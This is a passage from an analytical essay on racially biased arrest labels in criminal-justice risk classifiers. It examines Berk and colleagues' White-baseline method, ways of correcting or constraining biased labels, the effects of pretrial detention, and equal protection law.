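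Each omission changes who counts as alike. Without juvenile records, a 19-year-old with five juvenile arrests and a 19-year-old with none count as similarly situated if their adult records match. Berk and colleagues connect the use of juvenile records to the legal debate over how far immaturity reduces a young person's blame. Reduced blame is a good reason to ignore juvenile arrests when setting a punishment, but a less persuasive one when forecasting violence, because the magistrate wants to know what the person is likely to do.

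Prior adult arrests raise a similar difficulty. Sentencing guidelines often treat two people as similarly situated if they have the same conviction and criminal record, and exclude race, gender and income as irrelevant. Berk and colleagues ask whether the record should also be excluded if race and income helped produce it, and they see no satisfactory answer.

Accuracy can't decide which predictors are fair to use, because a predictor can be both informative and unfair. The developer can still fit the classifier with and without each disputed predictor and report how many people's forecasts change. The developer should also apply each reason for excluding a predictor consistently. If police discretion rules out arrests for loitering, it ought to rule out other arrests that depend heavily on discretion. Consulting stakeholders, as Berk and colleagues did, shows which predictors those people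 will accept, but anyone who disagrees is also entitled to a reason.

### Defining the baseline by wealth

Berk and colleagues wonder whether race stops mattering among offenders from affluent areas. If so, a developer could use affluent Black and White offenders together as the training baseline, instead of offenders of one race. The developer could test this by comparing detection rates for Black and White residents of the same affluent areas. The combined baseline would fail this test if police watch Black residents of a rich suburb more closely than their White neighbours.

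Even if the labels were fair enough, this baseline would do badly on several other claims. Police may be too lenient in rich areas, violent cases may be scarce, and the classifier could miss the importance of gangs. Selecting the training cases by postal code would also let postal codes influence every forecast, even though Berk and colleagues excluded them as predictors.

Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, use census data on income and define the 5 percent of people with the largest capital gains as privileged and everyone else as underprivileged. They first trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000, while giving men and women in the same occupation similar rates of favourable forecasts. This closed most of the gap between the sexes, but the classifier still forecast a high income for 90 percent of privileged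 men and 86 percent of privileged women, compared with 24 percent of underprivileged men and 22 percent of underprivileged women.

Roy and colleagues' alternative, socio-economic parity, requires underprivileged men and underprivileged women to get favourable forecasts as often as the whole population does. It also favours underprivileged people who put in more effort, measured in their example by working hours. They then trained a classifier to meet a stricter version that applies within each occupation. Among underprivileged women who worked long hours, the share with a favourable forecast rose from 35 to 56 percent. But false forecasts also became much more common in this group, where 47 percent of the women without a high income were now forecast to have one.

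This constrains a classifier trained on everyone, so it differs from baseline training. Its standard is also the population average rather than the treatment of the privileged group, which can make a large gap look small. Suppose the privileged are 5 percent of people and get favourable forecasts at a rate of 89 percent, while everyone else gets them at a rate of 23 percent. The average is then 26.3 percent, so the underprivileged are only 3.3 points below the average but 66 points below the privileged.

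Roy and colleagues propose finding the source of privilege by training a classifier only on the historically privileged group, such as men, and picking the numerical or ranked attribute that most affects its predictions. But the best predictor of men's income could be education or skill as easily as inherited wealth. Roy and colleagues accept that recognising privilege takes background knowledge. A court would also need to know how wealthy its defendants are, and without that information it would probably have to use postal codes instead.

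### Describing a group and setting a standard

Medicine distinguishes a reference from a standard. *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition* explains that a World Health Organization (WHO) committee in 1995 defined a reference as a basis for comparing populations, without any inference about what the differences mean. A standard is a desirable target and "thus involves a value judgement". Berkley (2019), in *Measuring growth*, contrasts how children usually grow with how they should grow.

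WHO's growth charts for children under five are standards. Researchers measured 8,440 children in six countries, choosing breastfed children of non-smoking mothers in conditions that shouldn't restrict growth. Borghi and Sachdev debate these charts in *Should a single growth standard be used to judge the nutritional status* (2024). Borghi, who works for WHO, argues that only 3 percent of the variation in length and height was between countries, compared with 70 percent between individuals. In a companion article (Sachdev and Borghi, 2024), Sachdev objects that the Indian children came from the richest 1 or 2 percent, and that Indian charts would halve the measured rate of growth failure. Borghi replies that local charts would hide deprivation.

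Older lung test equations used a description of a group as the standard for its health. They predicted lower lung function for Black people because healthy Black volunteers had lower readings, so doctors treated those readings as normal. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) found that new equations without race raised the share of Black patients classified as having restricted lungs from 26.8 to 37.5 percent. No perfect measure can settle which equations are right, but *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) cites evidence that the newly identified patients lose lung function faster. The volunteers counted as healthy if they had never smoked and had no symptoms, and *Author Reply* (Cooper and Stanojevic, 2026) argues that researchers should question that definition of health too.

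The NFL's $1 billion concussion settlement adjusted dementia test scores by race, as a rough proxy for social background, according to *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests*. Black retirees therefore had to score lower than White ones to count as impaired. Front Office Sports' *Black NFL Retirees Now Qualify for CTE Payouts After Retests* reports that after the league dropped the adjustment, administrators rescored nearly 650 tests, and 51 more men qualified for moderate-to-advanced dementia awards.

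A White baseline in risk assessment applies one standard to everyone, as the WHO growth charts do. But WHO chose children by the conditions they grew up in, whereas Berk and colleagues chose offenders by race and assumed that the White offenders had been treated well enough to serve as the standard.

### White people as the norm

One objection is that this choice entrenches the hierarchy it is meant to correct. Berk and colleagues' procedure leaves White offenders' records alone and rewrites every Black offender's record, as if being White were normal and being Black were a deviation. It also measures fairness by how White people are treated, so the most a Black offender can ask for is the same treatment, even if the courts treat White offenders badly.

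Berk and colleagues respond that any claim of fairness needs a comparison. They use the baseline only to specify what the classifier is fair compared to, and they say they make no larger claims about fairness. This is a reasonable defence of using the group as a reference. But a court that uses the classifier to help decide whom to release turns that reference into a standard. Berk and colleagues also require the training outcome to be reasonably fair, which is already a judgment about how police treat White people. A developer therefore still has to show that this treatment is right.

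Using White people as the norm can also do practical harm when groups have different needs. In an example from Coots and colleagues, lung cancer screening is worthwhile for people with a risk above 2 percent. The last column shows the threshold each group would need to match White people's screening rate.

| Group | Share with a risk above 2% | Threshold that gives a screening rate of 62% |
|---|---|---|
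| White | 62% | 2.0% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% |

Matching the White rate would deny screening to Black people with a risk between 2 and 2.6 percent, who could expect to benefit from it. It would also screen Hispanic and Asian people with a risk between 1.2 and 2 percent, who could expect more harm than good. Applying the same 2 percent threshold to everyone avoids both mistakes.

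Mapping Black offenders' records onto those of White offenders can do the same kind of harm, because it equalises the two groups' forecasts even if part of the difference in their records reflects a real difference in risk.

Lung specialists don't seem to favor a White norm either. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) asked 66 clinicians to rate possible replacements for race-specific equations from 1 to 5. The median rating was 2 for applying the White equation to everyone and 4 for an equation that averages the groups. The sample was small and mostly academic. The clinicians didn't have to explain these ratings, so their reasons may have been medical.

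A developer could answer much of the objection by defining the baseline in terms of treatment, as WHO did with living conditions. For example, it could consist of people from areas where police solve a similar share of robberies and stop people only on specific suspicion. White offenders might still supply most of the records, but the baseline would include Black offenders who had received the same treatment and exclude White offenders from over-policed areas. Measuring treatment is harder than reading someone's race from a form, but officials could defend the standard without arguing that White people should be the norm.

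## What to do when no group's labels are fair enough

A developer may find that no group's arrests are good enough to use as the baseline for drug possession, and perhaps for other offences in a city whose records nobody trusts. The developer can then look for a better label, try to correct the arrest data, constrain the forecasts, or avoid giving a precise forecast. Most of these remedies need information that arrest records don't contain.

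### A better label

The simplest change is to stop counting minor arrests. Arrests for serious violence are less biased between Black and White offenders than drug arrests, and closer to what a magistrate wants to prevent. Somebody still has to decide what counts as violence. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (a law article, not the Rambachan and Roth paper of nearly the same name), Mayson (2019) asks whether burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving should count. She argues that officials should decide this based on law and policy, not on which data are easiest to get.

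Violent arrests are rarer than arrests of any kind, which makes them harder to forecast accurately. In the arraignment records that Berk and Elzarka used, 43 percent of people had a new arrest of some kind, but only 10 percent had a violent one. Consider a classifier that finds 70 percent of the people with the outcome and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. When it predicted an arrest of any kind, it would be right 73 percent of the time, but when it predicted a violent arrest, it would be right only 28 percent of the time. A classifier for violent arrests would also have fewer arrests to learn from, so its error rates would probably be higher. Mayson reports that the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing decided it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Mayson thinks a court in that position should accept that it can't predict violence well enough, rather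 than predict a more common event.

Convictions look safer than arrests because they require more evidence. Berk and colleagues still prefer arrests because of the problems with plea bargaining. Using convictions also does little to correct unequal detection rates. In the earlier example, with 1,000 people in each group, police arrested 50 offenders and 8 innocent people in group A, and 80 offenders and 16 innocent people in group B. Suppose courts convict 60 percent of the arrested offenders and 10 percent of the arrested innocent people.

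| Label | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 5.8% | 9.6% | 1.66 |
| Conviction | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.61 |
| Conviction, if courts convict 70% of group B's arrested offenders | 3.1% | 5.8% | 1.87 |

Using convictions instead of arrests as labels removes most of the false arrests, but group B still looks 61 percent more dangerous. If prosecutors get guilty pleas more easily from group B, the gap is wider than it was with arrests.

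*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, uses convictions as a check on arrests. It says Black people have a higher arrest rate for violent crime than White people but a lower conviction rate, which would suggest that many of the arrests were unjustified. The conviction figures it cites don't show this. Black people made up 39 percent of people convicted of violent felonies in state courts in 2006, which is no lower than their 36 percent share of arrests for serious non-fatal violence in 2018.

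Surveys of victims and drug users don't depend on police records, but nobody can match the answers to particular defendants, so the surveys can't label individual cases. Hospitals had an easier problem when costs turned out to be a poor label for illness, because patients' records also contained diagnoses. Courts have no second record of a person's offences. They could pay for confidential interviews with a sample of released people, but those people would have obvious reasons to leave out offences.

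Surveys can supply a ratio of detection rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people made up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users and 29 percent of drug arrests. By the formula used earlier for violent crime, a Black user was 2.9 times as likely to be arrested as another user. If police arrested no innocent people, a developer could divide the forecasts of drug arrest for Black defendants by 2.9 to put everyone on the same scale. The results would still be forecasts of arrest at the detection rate other people face. The ratio can therefore give equal treatment, much as a baseline group would, but it doesn't reveal anyone's true risk. A national ratio could also be badly wrong for a particular city.

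### Undoing the errors

If someone knows the error rates, arithmetic can turn the risk of arrest back into the risk of offending. By the earlier formula, a classifier trained on arrests learns *r* = *f* + (*d* − *f*) × *p*, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false arrest rate. Solving for *p*, the chance of an offence, gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

For group B, *r* is 9.6 percent. With the correct values of *f* and *d*, 2 and 40 percent, *p* comes out at 20 percent, as it should. If the developer thinks that the detection rate is 30 percent, the answer is 27 percent. Other guesses give very different answers from the same arrest records:

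| | *d* = 20% | *d* = 30% | *d* = 40% | *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0% | 48% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| *f* = 2% | 42% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| *f* = 4% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 12% |

The records do set some limits. If *d* and *f* are the same for everyone in the group, *f* can't be higher than the arrest rate of the safest people, and *d* can't be lower than the arrest rate of the most dangerous. But if those two arrest rates are 3 and 35 percent, *p* could still be anything from 7 to 27 percent.

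A developer who knows each group's error rates can build the correction into the training. One way is to replace each label with a number that is right on average. If *d* is the share of offenders who are arrested and *f* is the share of non-offenders who are arrested, an arrest counts as (1 − *f*)/(*d* − *f*) offenders and a non-arrest as −*f*/(*d* − *f*). In group A, where *d* is 25 percent and *f* is 1 percent, an arrest counts as 4.1 and a non-arrest as −0.04. In group B, the values are 2.6 and −0.05. Group A has 58 arrests and 942 non-arrests, and group B has 96 arrests and 904 non-arrests. The unrounded values add up to 200 offenders in each group.

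The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 people in group A, the standard error of the 20 percent estimate is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if every label were correct. Matching the precision of correct labels would take about six times as many people.

A more serious problem is that error rates can vary within a group, as the arrest figures for Memphis and Nashville suggest. In their sensitivity analysis of COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues note that assuming constant error rates within each group would narrow their bounds, but they don't rely on that assumption. Suppose group B's detection rate is 60 percent in one neighbourhood and 20 percent in another, and everyone has a 20 percent chance of offending. A classifier that can identify the neighbourhoods learns risks of 13.6 and 5.6 percent. Correcting both with the average detection rate of 40 percent gives 31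 and 9 percent, which still leaves a large bias between neighbourhoods.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, replace the error rates with a different assumption. The developer names a fairness criterion that the true labels would satisfy, such as prediction parity. The method then assumes that the recorded labels are the smallest distortion of the true ones, in an information-theoretic sense, that could produce the observed violation. Under this assumption, reweighting the training cases is enough to correct the labels. The developer finds the weights as follows:

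1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all cases.
2. Measure how far its forecasts are from meeting the criterion.
3. In the group with too many forecasts of arrest, give arrests less weight and non-arrests more. Do the reverse in the other group.
4. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat until the gap closes.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a different mix of people.

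In the running example, a classifier that can tell the two groups apart ends up with a weight of 0.57 on arrests in group A and non-arrests in group B, and 0.43 on the other cases. Both groups then get the same forecast, as they should, but it is 7.5 percent when the true risk is 20 percent. The theorem is correct, but its assumption doesn't fit this example, because police missed most of the offences in both groups and a much smaller distortion could have produced the same gap. The method in effect uses a baseline between the two groups. If group B really did offend more, the method would also erase that difference, because the developer assumed there wasn't one.

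Another approach is to model how the errors arise. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tested this on celebrity photographs with unreliable labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels raised the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18 percent. Training on the original labels achieved part of that gain when the errors were modelled as dependent on smiles, high cheekbones and blurry images. A court would find it harder to choose the right factors because it has no cleaned labels to show which ones are associated with the errors.

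### Hiding group membership from the classifier

A developer can make it harder for the classifier to learn the labels' bias instead of correcting the labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a formula for how much of this bias reaches the scores a model gives to written applications. Suppose that the labels are *b* points too high for men and *b* points too low for women, and that each application has a male and a female version. The model's inputs for each version imply some probability that the applicant is a man, and Δ is the average difference between the two versions' probabilities. Label bias then adds 2*b* × Δ to the average gap between the two versions' scores.

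If *b* is 5 points and the full text shifts that chance by 70 percentage points, the model inherits a gap of 7 points. If the inputs are instead ratings on stated criteria, and these shift the chance by only 10 percentage points, the inherited gap is 1 point.

False labels did less to widen the gap between men and women when Ceccon and colleagues removed predictors from census data one at a time, starting with the one most closely related to sex.

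This remedy is easy to carry out and requires no error rates, but it spreads the label bias over everyone instead of removing it, as with the shared forecast of 7.7 percent in the running example. It is also difficult to apply to criminal records, where prior arrests are both a useful predictor and a sign of heavy policing.

### Constraining the forecasts

Making a classifier satisfy a parity criterion usually lowers its accuracy on the recorded labels, but when those labels are wrong, it can make the classifier more accurate on the true ones. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to identify the same share of positive cases in each group.

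Suppose two groups of 1,000 job applicants each contain 200 qualified people, who are easy to recognise from their applications. Past managers recorded all 200 as qualified in group A, but only 80 in group B, missing the other 120 at random. An ordinary classifier that can tell the groups apart will accept the 200 qualified people in group A and nobody in group B, because this makes only 80 mistakes by the recorded labels, while accepting the qualified people in both groups makes 120.

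Equal opportunity rules out the ordinary classifier, which finds all of the recorded positives in group A and none in group B. Among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint, the correct one makes the fewest recorded mistakes. (Rejecting everybody would make 280.)

Classification parity, which also requires equal false positive rates, would rule out the correct classifier. Measured against the recorded labels, that classifier has a false positive rate of 13 percent in group B and zero in group A. Blum and Stangl also find prediction parity inadequate. Reweighting does work, and in this example it means counting each recorded positive in group B 2.9 times, so that the group's ratio of positive to negative labels matches group A's.

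The proof needs strong assumptions. Both groups must have the same true base rate. The biased errors must only mislabel the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, and must do so at random. The predictors must also separate positive cases from negative ones, apart from random noise that is equally common in both groups. This last assumption describes crime poorly, because people's risks vary gradually and don't fall into two types.

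If police miss offences at random in a less policed group, that group corresponds to group B, since some of its positive labels are missing. The constraint would then correct the classifier by making it flag more people in the less policed group rather than fewer people in the other group.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use COMPAS data to argue that fairness constraints reduce accuracy less than they appear to. Rearrest is a biased measure of crime, so a constraint can make a classifier worse at predicting rearrest without making it worse at predicting crime. They trained a logistic regression to reproduce COMPAS's high and low scores, then searched for versions that nearly met a parity criterion. Under prediction parity, agreement with the COMPAS scores fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for others.

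They also compared the forecasts with recorded reoffending within two years. The figures below are calculated from their counts for 621 Black defendants and 623 others, before and after each constraint was applied.

| | Black defendants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction parity: forecasts that were right | 73% → 59% | 76% → 72% |
| Prediction parity: reoffenders rated high-risk | 59% → 5% | 31% → 4% |
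| Equal error rates: forecasts that were right | 75% → 74% | 78% → 78% |
| Equal error rates: reoffenders rated high-risk | 76% → 49% | 50% → 28% |

The prediction parity result only weakly supports their argument, because the classifier reached near-equality by rating 98 percent of Black defendants and 99 percent of the others as low-risk, so it hardly predicts anything. The constraint on error rates supports it better, since accuracy barely changed even when measured against the labels they consider biased. Under this constraint, the classifier found many fewer reoffenders but also made many fewer false alarms.

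Biased arrests don't necessarily justify lowering Black defendants' risk forecasts. If police watch Black defendants more closely, many of the additional arrests will be for real offences, so a low-risk forecast for those people would still be wrong. The false labels would mostly belong to White offenders whom police missed, and correcting them would mean raising White defendants' forecasts. Lowering Black defendants' forecasts makes them more accurate only if police arrested innocent people or made arrests for things that shouldn't concern the court. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a good case that some arrests shouldn't concern the court, since COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, while they think a court should care about violence. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, so officials still need to estimate how biased the arrests are.

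A less contentious suggestion in the same article comes from research on "model multiplicity". Developers can nearly always find several classifiers that are about equally accurate, and some will have smaller racial gaps than others. Searching for those with smaller gaps requires no theory about label bias.

### Testing remedies against correct labels

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on images with trusted labels. The models draw an outline around an object and are scored on how well it overlaps with the correct outline. In photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the training outlines for half of the women but none of the men. In images of skin lesions, they gave half of the darker-skinned group outlines from annotators who drew loosely. In a third dataset, tinted images of cells got coarser outlines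 than untinted ones. The table shows the true gap in overlap between the groups, in percentage points.

| Method | Faces | Skin lesions | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
| Prediction parity constraint | 5.6 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Equal error rates constraint | 5.7 | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| Bootstrapping, a method for random label errors | 5.8 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Reference group's labelling style for everyone | 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

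The constraints and the method for random errors didn't help with faces and left most of the gap in the other datasets. The last method is close to baseline training. The model learns from both groups, with a separate setting for each group's labelling style, and then uses the reference group's setting for everyone. This method did much better on faces and skin lesions. On cells, where the two styles differed only slightly, it did no better than the constraints.

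A court could do something similar by training on everyone, with group membership as a predictor, and then entering the baseline group for every defendant when making predictions. This is Fisher and Kadane's I′ = 1, and it uses records that training on the baseline group alone would discard. But if the model lets prior arrests have a different effect in each group, the other groups' records add little. The method also needs one group with cleaner labels, and Parikh and colleagues warn that it may reproduce the bias if every group's labels are biased. They tried picking the reference group automatically, by choosing the one whose labels the model fit more easily early in training, but labels can also be easy to fit because the images are simple.

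Their results show how misleading an audit on faulty labels can be. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50 to 75 percent, the gap measured on the faulty labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

Parikh and colleagues also looked for false labels by flagging places where a model's confident prediction differed from the outline it was given. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from zero to half, the flagged share rose from 3 to 15 percent for women and stayed near 3 percent for men. The signal weakened when all of the women's outlines were wrong, because the model had learned the mistake. Arrests would be harder to check this way, because someone with a risky record who wasn't arrested may not have offended.

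### Reporting a range

A developer who can't determine the error rates exactly can report the range of risks consistent with the plausible rates. If outside evidence puts group B's detection rate between 30 and 50 percent and its false arrest rate between 0 and 2 percent, the developer would replace the learned risk of 9.6 percent with a range of 16 to 32 percent.

That is enough for some decisions. A court that detains people at a risk of 50 percent would release this person whatever the true rates are, and a court with a threshold of 10 percent would detain them. If the threshold is 25 percent, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and officials need a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the state has to justify detention, the court should detain someone only if the whole range is above the threshold, so it would release this person.

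Reporting ranges also discourages unsupported comparisons between groups. If group A's detection rate is between 20 and 30 percent and its false arrest rate is at most 1 percent, its learned risk of 5.8 percent corresponds to an offending rate of 17 to 29 percent. This overlaps with group B's range, so the arrest records can't show which group is more likely to offend. The limits on these rates come from surveys, and someone who distrusts the surveys will distrust the range too.

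### Declining to predict

Mayson goes further, arguing that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion and that these "cannot justify state coercion". All prediction treats the past as a guide to the future, and people can't correct the forecasts because they hardly ever know how far arrests distort the picture of past crime.

The argument is strongest against predicting "any arrest". The typical arrest is for something too minor to be good evidence of danger, and the racial skew in arrests makes the evidence even weaker. Mayson is more willing to consider predicting arrests for violent crimes but sees problems there too. For example, if White communities report less of their domestic violence, arrests will understate that violence even if police treat every report alike.

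A ban on all distortion, taken literally, would rule out every crime record. A more workable test would be whether the decision stays the same under plausible errors in the labels, which analysts can check by calculating a range of results under different assumptions about those errors. Forecasts of drug arrests would often fail this test, while forecasts of robbery might pass.

In 2018, more than a hundred civil rights organisations said that courts should not use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. The usual reply is that courts without a classifier still make predictions. Mayson rejects the organisations' position because judges rely on the same criminal histories, may add their own prejudices, and can't always explain their reasons. It is at least possible to measure a classifier's racial effects. Mayson also cites a 2016 review that found structured assessments more accurate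 than unstructured ones, but cautions that the evidence isn't conclusive. In one study, untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS.

Giving judges a classifier does not remove their discretion. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research from Virginia in which judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than they gave White defendants with the same risk score.

These are good objections to banning the software and changing nothing else, but they don't answer Mayson's argument, which applies to a judge's guess as much as to a computer's forecast. If courts followed that argument consistently, magistrates would stop considering some risks. For example, they might decide whether to release someone without anyone estimating the chance of another drug arrest. That would require changing the rules for release, which developers can't do.

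Where the records are good enough to use, Mayson would have courts respond to high risk with support whenever possible. A federal reentry court in Pennsylvania, for example, helps people leaving prison to find housing, work and treatment. Over eleven years, 15 percent of its participants had a new arrest or lost their parole, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people outside the programme, although those who joined may have been more motivated. With this approach, someone wrongly rated high risk would be offered help instead of being jailed. Biased labels would still matter, because a group whose offences police overlook would be offered less help.

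## Who gains, who loses and what the law allows

Berk and colleagues claim that their method helps Black offenders without hurting White ones. They call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. White offenders' forecasts don't depend on Black offenders' records, and Black offenders get forecasts like those of White offenders, which should help them if White offenders are the advantaged group. Berk and Elzarka had already made the claim for training on White offenders alone. They contrasted their approach with affirmative action in college admissions, where some White applicants lose places they would otherwise have won.

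The claim covers groups of offenders only. Berk and colleagues make no formal claim about individuals, and victims don't enter into it.

### Unchanged compared with what?

White offenders' forecasts stay the same only when compared with those from a classifier already trained on White offenders alone. A court's existing risk tool was probably trained on all offenders, so replacing it will change White offenders' forecasts too.

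Whether training on one group raises or lowers forecasts depends on the records. In the example of two unequally policed groups, training on the less policed one lowers everybody's forecast from the pooled 7.7 percent to 5.8 percent, so members of both groups gain. But in the example where each prior arrest was a stronger sign of risk among White offenders, training only on White offenders raised both groups' average forecasts. In Berk and Elzarka's tables, forecasts of violence went from 12 percent for both groups to 9 percent for White offenders and 16 percent for Black offenders. If the doubtful pooled tables are right, the advantaged group gained and the disadvantaged group lost. Berk and colleagues' mapping step is meant to remove that loss.

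A court without any risk tool would have to compare the classifier with its magistrates' decisions. Magistrates had released everyone in Berk and colleagues' data, but the classifier flagged 13,221 of the 46,378 White offenders in the test data. Of those flagged, 1,975 were later arrested for a violent crime. Berk and colleagues suggest that a court could prevent about 2,000 violent crimes among White offenders by detaining everyone flagged. That may be a good reason to use the classifier, but the court would also detain 11,246 White offenders who were not later arrested for a violent crime. Those people would be worse off. Some of the people whom magistrates detained might gain, but the data don't include them.

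So the Pareto claim is true of one comparison, between a White-trained classifier with the mapping and the same classifier without it, but no court is known to be choosing between those two.

### A fixed number of places

Berk and colleagues compare their method with Title IX, the 1972 US law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. Women as a group gained their own college sports teams, and men didn't have to lose anything if athletics budgets grew enough. The method can likewise benefit Black offenders without making anyone else worse off, but only if the court is willing to detain fewer people.

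Suppose a court has 1,000 White and 2,000 Black offenders and detains everyone the classifier flags. At the rates Berk and colleagues found before mapping, 28 percent for White offenders and 41 percent for Black offenders, it detains 280 White and 820 Black offenders, 1,100 in total. If the mapping lowers the Black rate to 28 percent, the court detains 840 people. The 260 people no longer detained are all Black, and nothing changes for White offenders.

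If the court still detains 1,100 people and picks those with the highest scores, it will detain about 37 percent of each group, because the mapping has made the two groups' scores alike.

| | White offenders detained | Black offenders detained |
|---|---|---|
| Before mapping | 280 | 820 |
| After mapping, same threshold | 280 | 560 |
| After mapping, same number of places | 367 | 733 |

In the last row, 87 White offenders go to jail so that 87 Black offenders can go home. This could still be fairer than the old arrangement, but it is no longer a Pareto improvement because, as in Cotton's labour market, one group gains only because the other loses. Most courts don't have to fill a jail, so the problem is more likely where officials release people in order of risk until the jail population falls below a legal limit.

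### A gain for the group and its members

A group's average forecast can fall while the forecasts for some of its members rise. Suppose three Black offenders have 0, 2 and 9 prior arrests, and three White offenders have 1, 2 and 4. Optimal transport matches the two groups in order from fewest arrests to most, so the Black offenders' records become 1, 2 and 4. Their average number of arrests falls from 3.7 to 2.3, but the person who had never been arrested is now recorded as having one arrest. If the classifier treats a first arrest as a strong sign of risk, that person could be detained because of it.

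In Berk and Elzarka's forecasts of violence, the partial results for property crime suggest that the first 25 prior arrests make a large difference and that further ones add almost nothing. If other arrest counts work similarly, taking five arrests off a very long record may barely help one person, while adding one to an empty record does real harm to another.

A developer could check for this by counting how many Black offenders get a higher forecast after mapping than before. Berk and colleagues report only group totals. A simple rule, such as using the lower of the two forecasts, would protect these offenders, but the groups' forecasts would no longer match exactly.

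### Victims and people detained needlessly

Berk and Elzarka warn that any method that discounts prior records or re-arrests also discounts the harm to victims of those crimes. This warning is hard to reconcile with their own Pareto claim. They point out that magistrates already release more Black than White offenders who are later arrested for a violent crime. Because most violence is between people of the same race, Black victims suffer most of the harm from those mistakes.

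National figures support part of this. The FBI's homicide data for 2019 list 13,927 murder victims, of whom 7,484, or 54 percent, were Black. For violence in general, most of which is simple assault, the rate was lower for Black people than for White people. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Criminal Victimization, 2018* gives 20.4 violent victimisations per 1,000 Black people aged 12 or over and 24.7 per 1,000 White people. The gap by income was larger, with 40.8 per 1,000 in households earning less than $25,000 and 16.3 in those earning $200,000 or more. The concern about victims in disadvantaged areas is therefore well founded, and for Black victims it is strongest for the most serious crimes.

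The results before mapping give a rough estimate of the trade-off. The White-trained classifier flagged 410 out of 1,000 Black offenders. Parity with White offenders would reduce this to 280, so a court that detained everyone flagged would release 130 more people. About 18 percent of the flagged Black offenders had a violent arrest. If the 130 are typical of those flagged, about 23 would be arrested for violence, and the other 107 would be spared a detention that prevented no such arrest.

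Berk and colleagues' cost ratio counts one missed arrest as heavily as eight false alarms, so the 23 missed arrests are equivalent to 184 false alarms, more than the 107 avoided. The 130 would probably be less risky than the average flagged person, but at this ratio releasing them would do more harm than good unless fewer than about 15 had a violent arrest. An official who accepts both the ratio and the arrest records therefore has no reason to want this change. Supporters would have to argue that Black offenders' arrests overstate their violence, or that the ratio is wrong. National evidence supports the first argument only weakly for robbery and aggravated assault, but much more strongly for drug offences.

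However, this calculation overstates the benefit of detention. The classifier predicts arrests over 21 months, but pretrial detention ends with the case, often much sooner. Someone who would be arrested in the twentieth month would probably have been released by then, so detention would not prevent that arrest.

Detention also does harm that the cost ratio may not reflect. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied defendants in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, where chance largely determined whether a defendant got a strict or a lenient bail judge. Release lowered the probability of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer people pleaded guilty, and raised the probability of formal employment three to four years later by 9.4 points. For the 107 people in the example, effects of this size would mean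 about 15 fewer convictions and 10 more people in formal jobs. Dobbie and colleagues also found that detention had no clear net effect on future crime, because it prevented some offences while the case was pending but led to more afterwards.

Their estimates describe defendants on whom judges disagree, so they are more relevant to borderline cases than to the most dangerous people. They also combine minor crimes with serious ones. Even so, they are good evidence that jailing borderline defendants does less for victims than a count of missed arrests implies. The claim that nobody loses still does not hold, because Black residents include victims as well as offenders, and a change can help one group while hurting the other.

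### Equal protection and the Harvard ruling

The method also treats people differently by race, which raises the question of whether a public court in the United States may use it. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts governments, and judges apply "strict scrutiny" when a government classifies individuals by race. Even if its motive is good, the government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

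The two steps of the method use race differently. During training, the developer selects cases by race, but the finished classifier doesn't use race as an input and gives two people with the same record the same forecast. The mapping step does use each defendant's race. If a Black and a White defendant have identical records, it changes the Black defendant's record but not the White defendant's, so their forecasts can differ solely because of race. The White defendant isn't worse off than before, but he can complain that a Black defendant with the same record was released.

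The Supreme Court strengthened such complaints in 2023, when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Department of Justice (2025) quotes the ruling's statement that equal protection "cannot mean one thing when applied to one individual" and something else for a person of another colour. The Court also called college admissions "zero-sum", because a preference for some applicants disadvantages the rest. Berk and colleagues could reply that detention isn't zero-sum, which is another reason the number of places matters. That reply probably wouldn't be enough, because the racial classification triggers strict scrutiny even if nobody loses. Berk and colleagues list equal protection as a hurdle, along with the rule that a person must show a real injury to sue in federal court.

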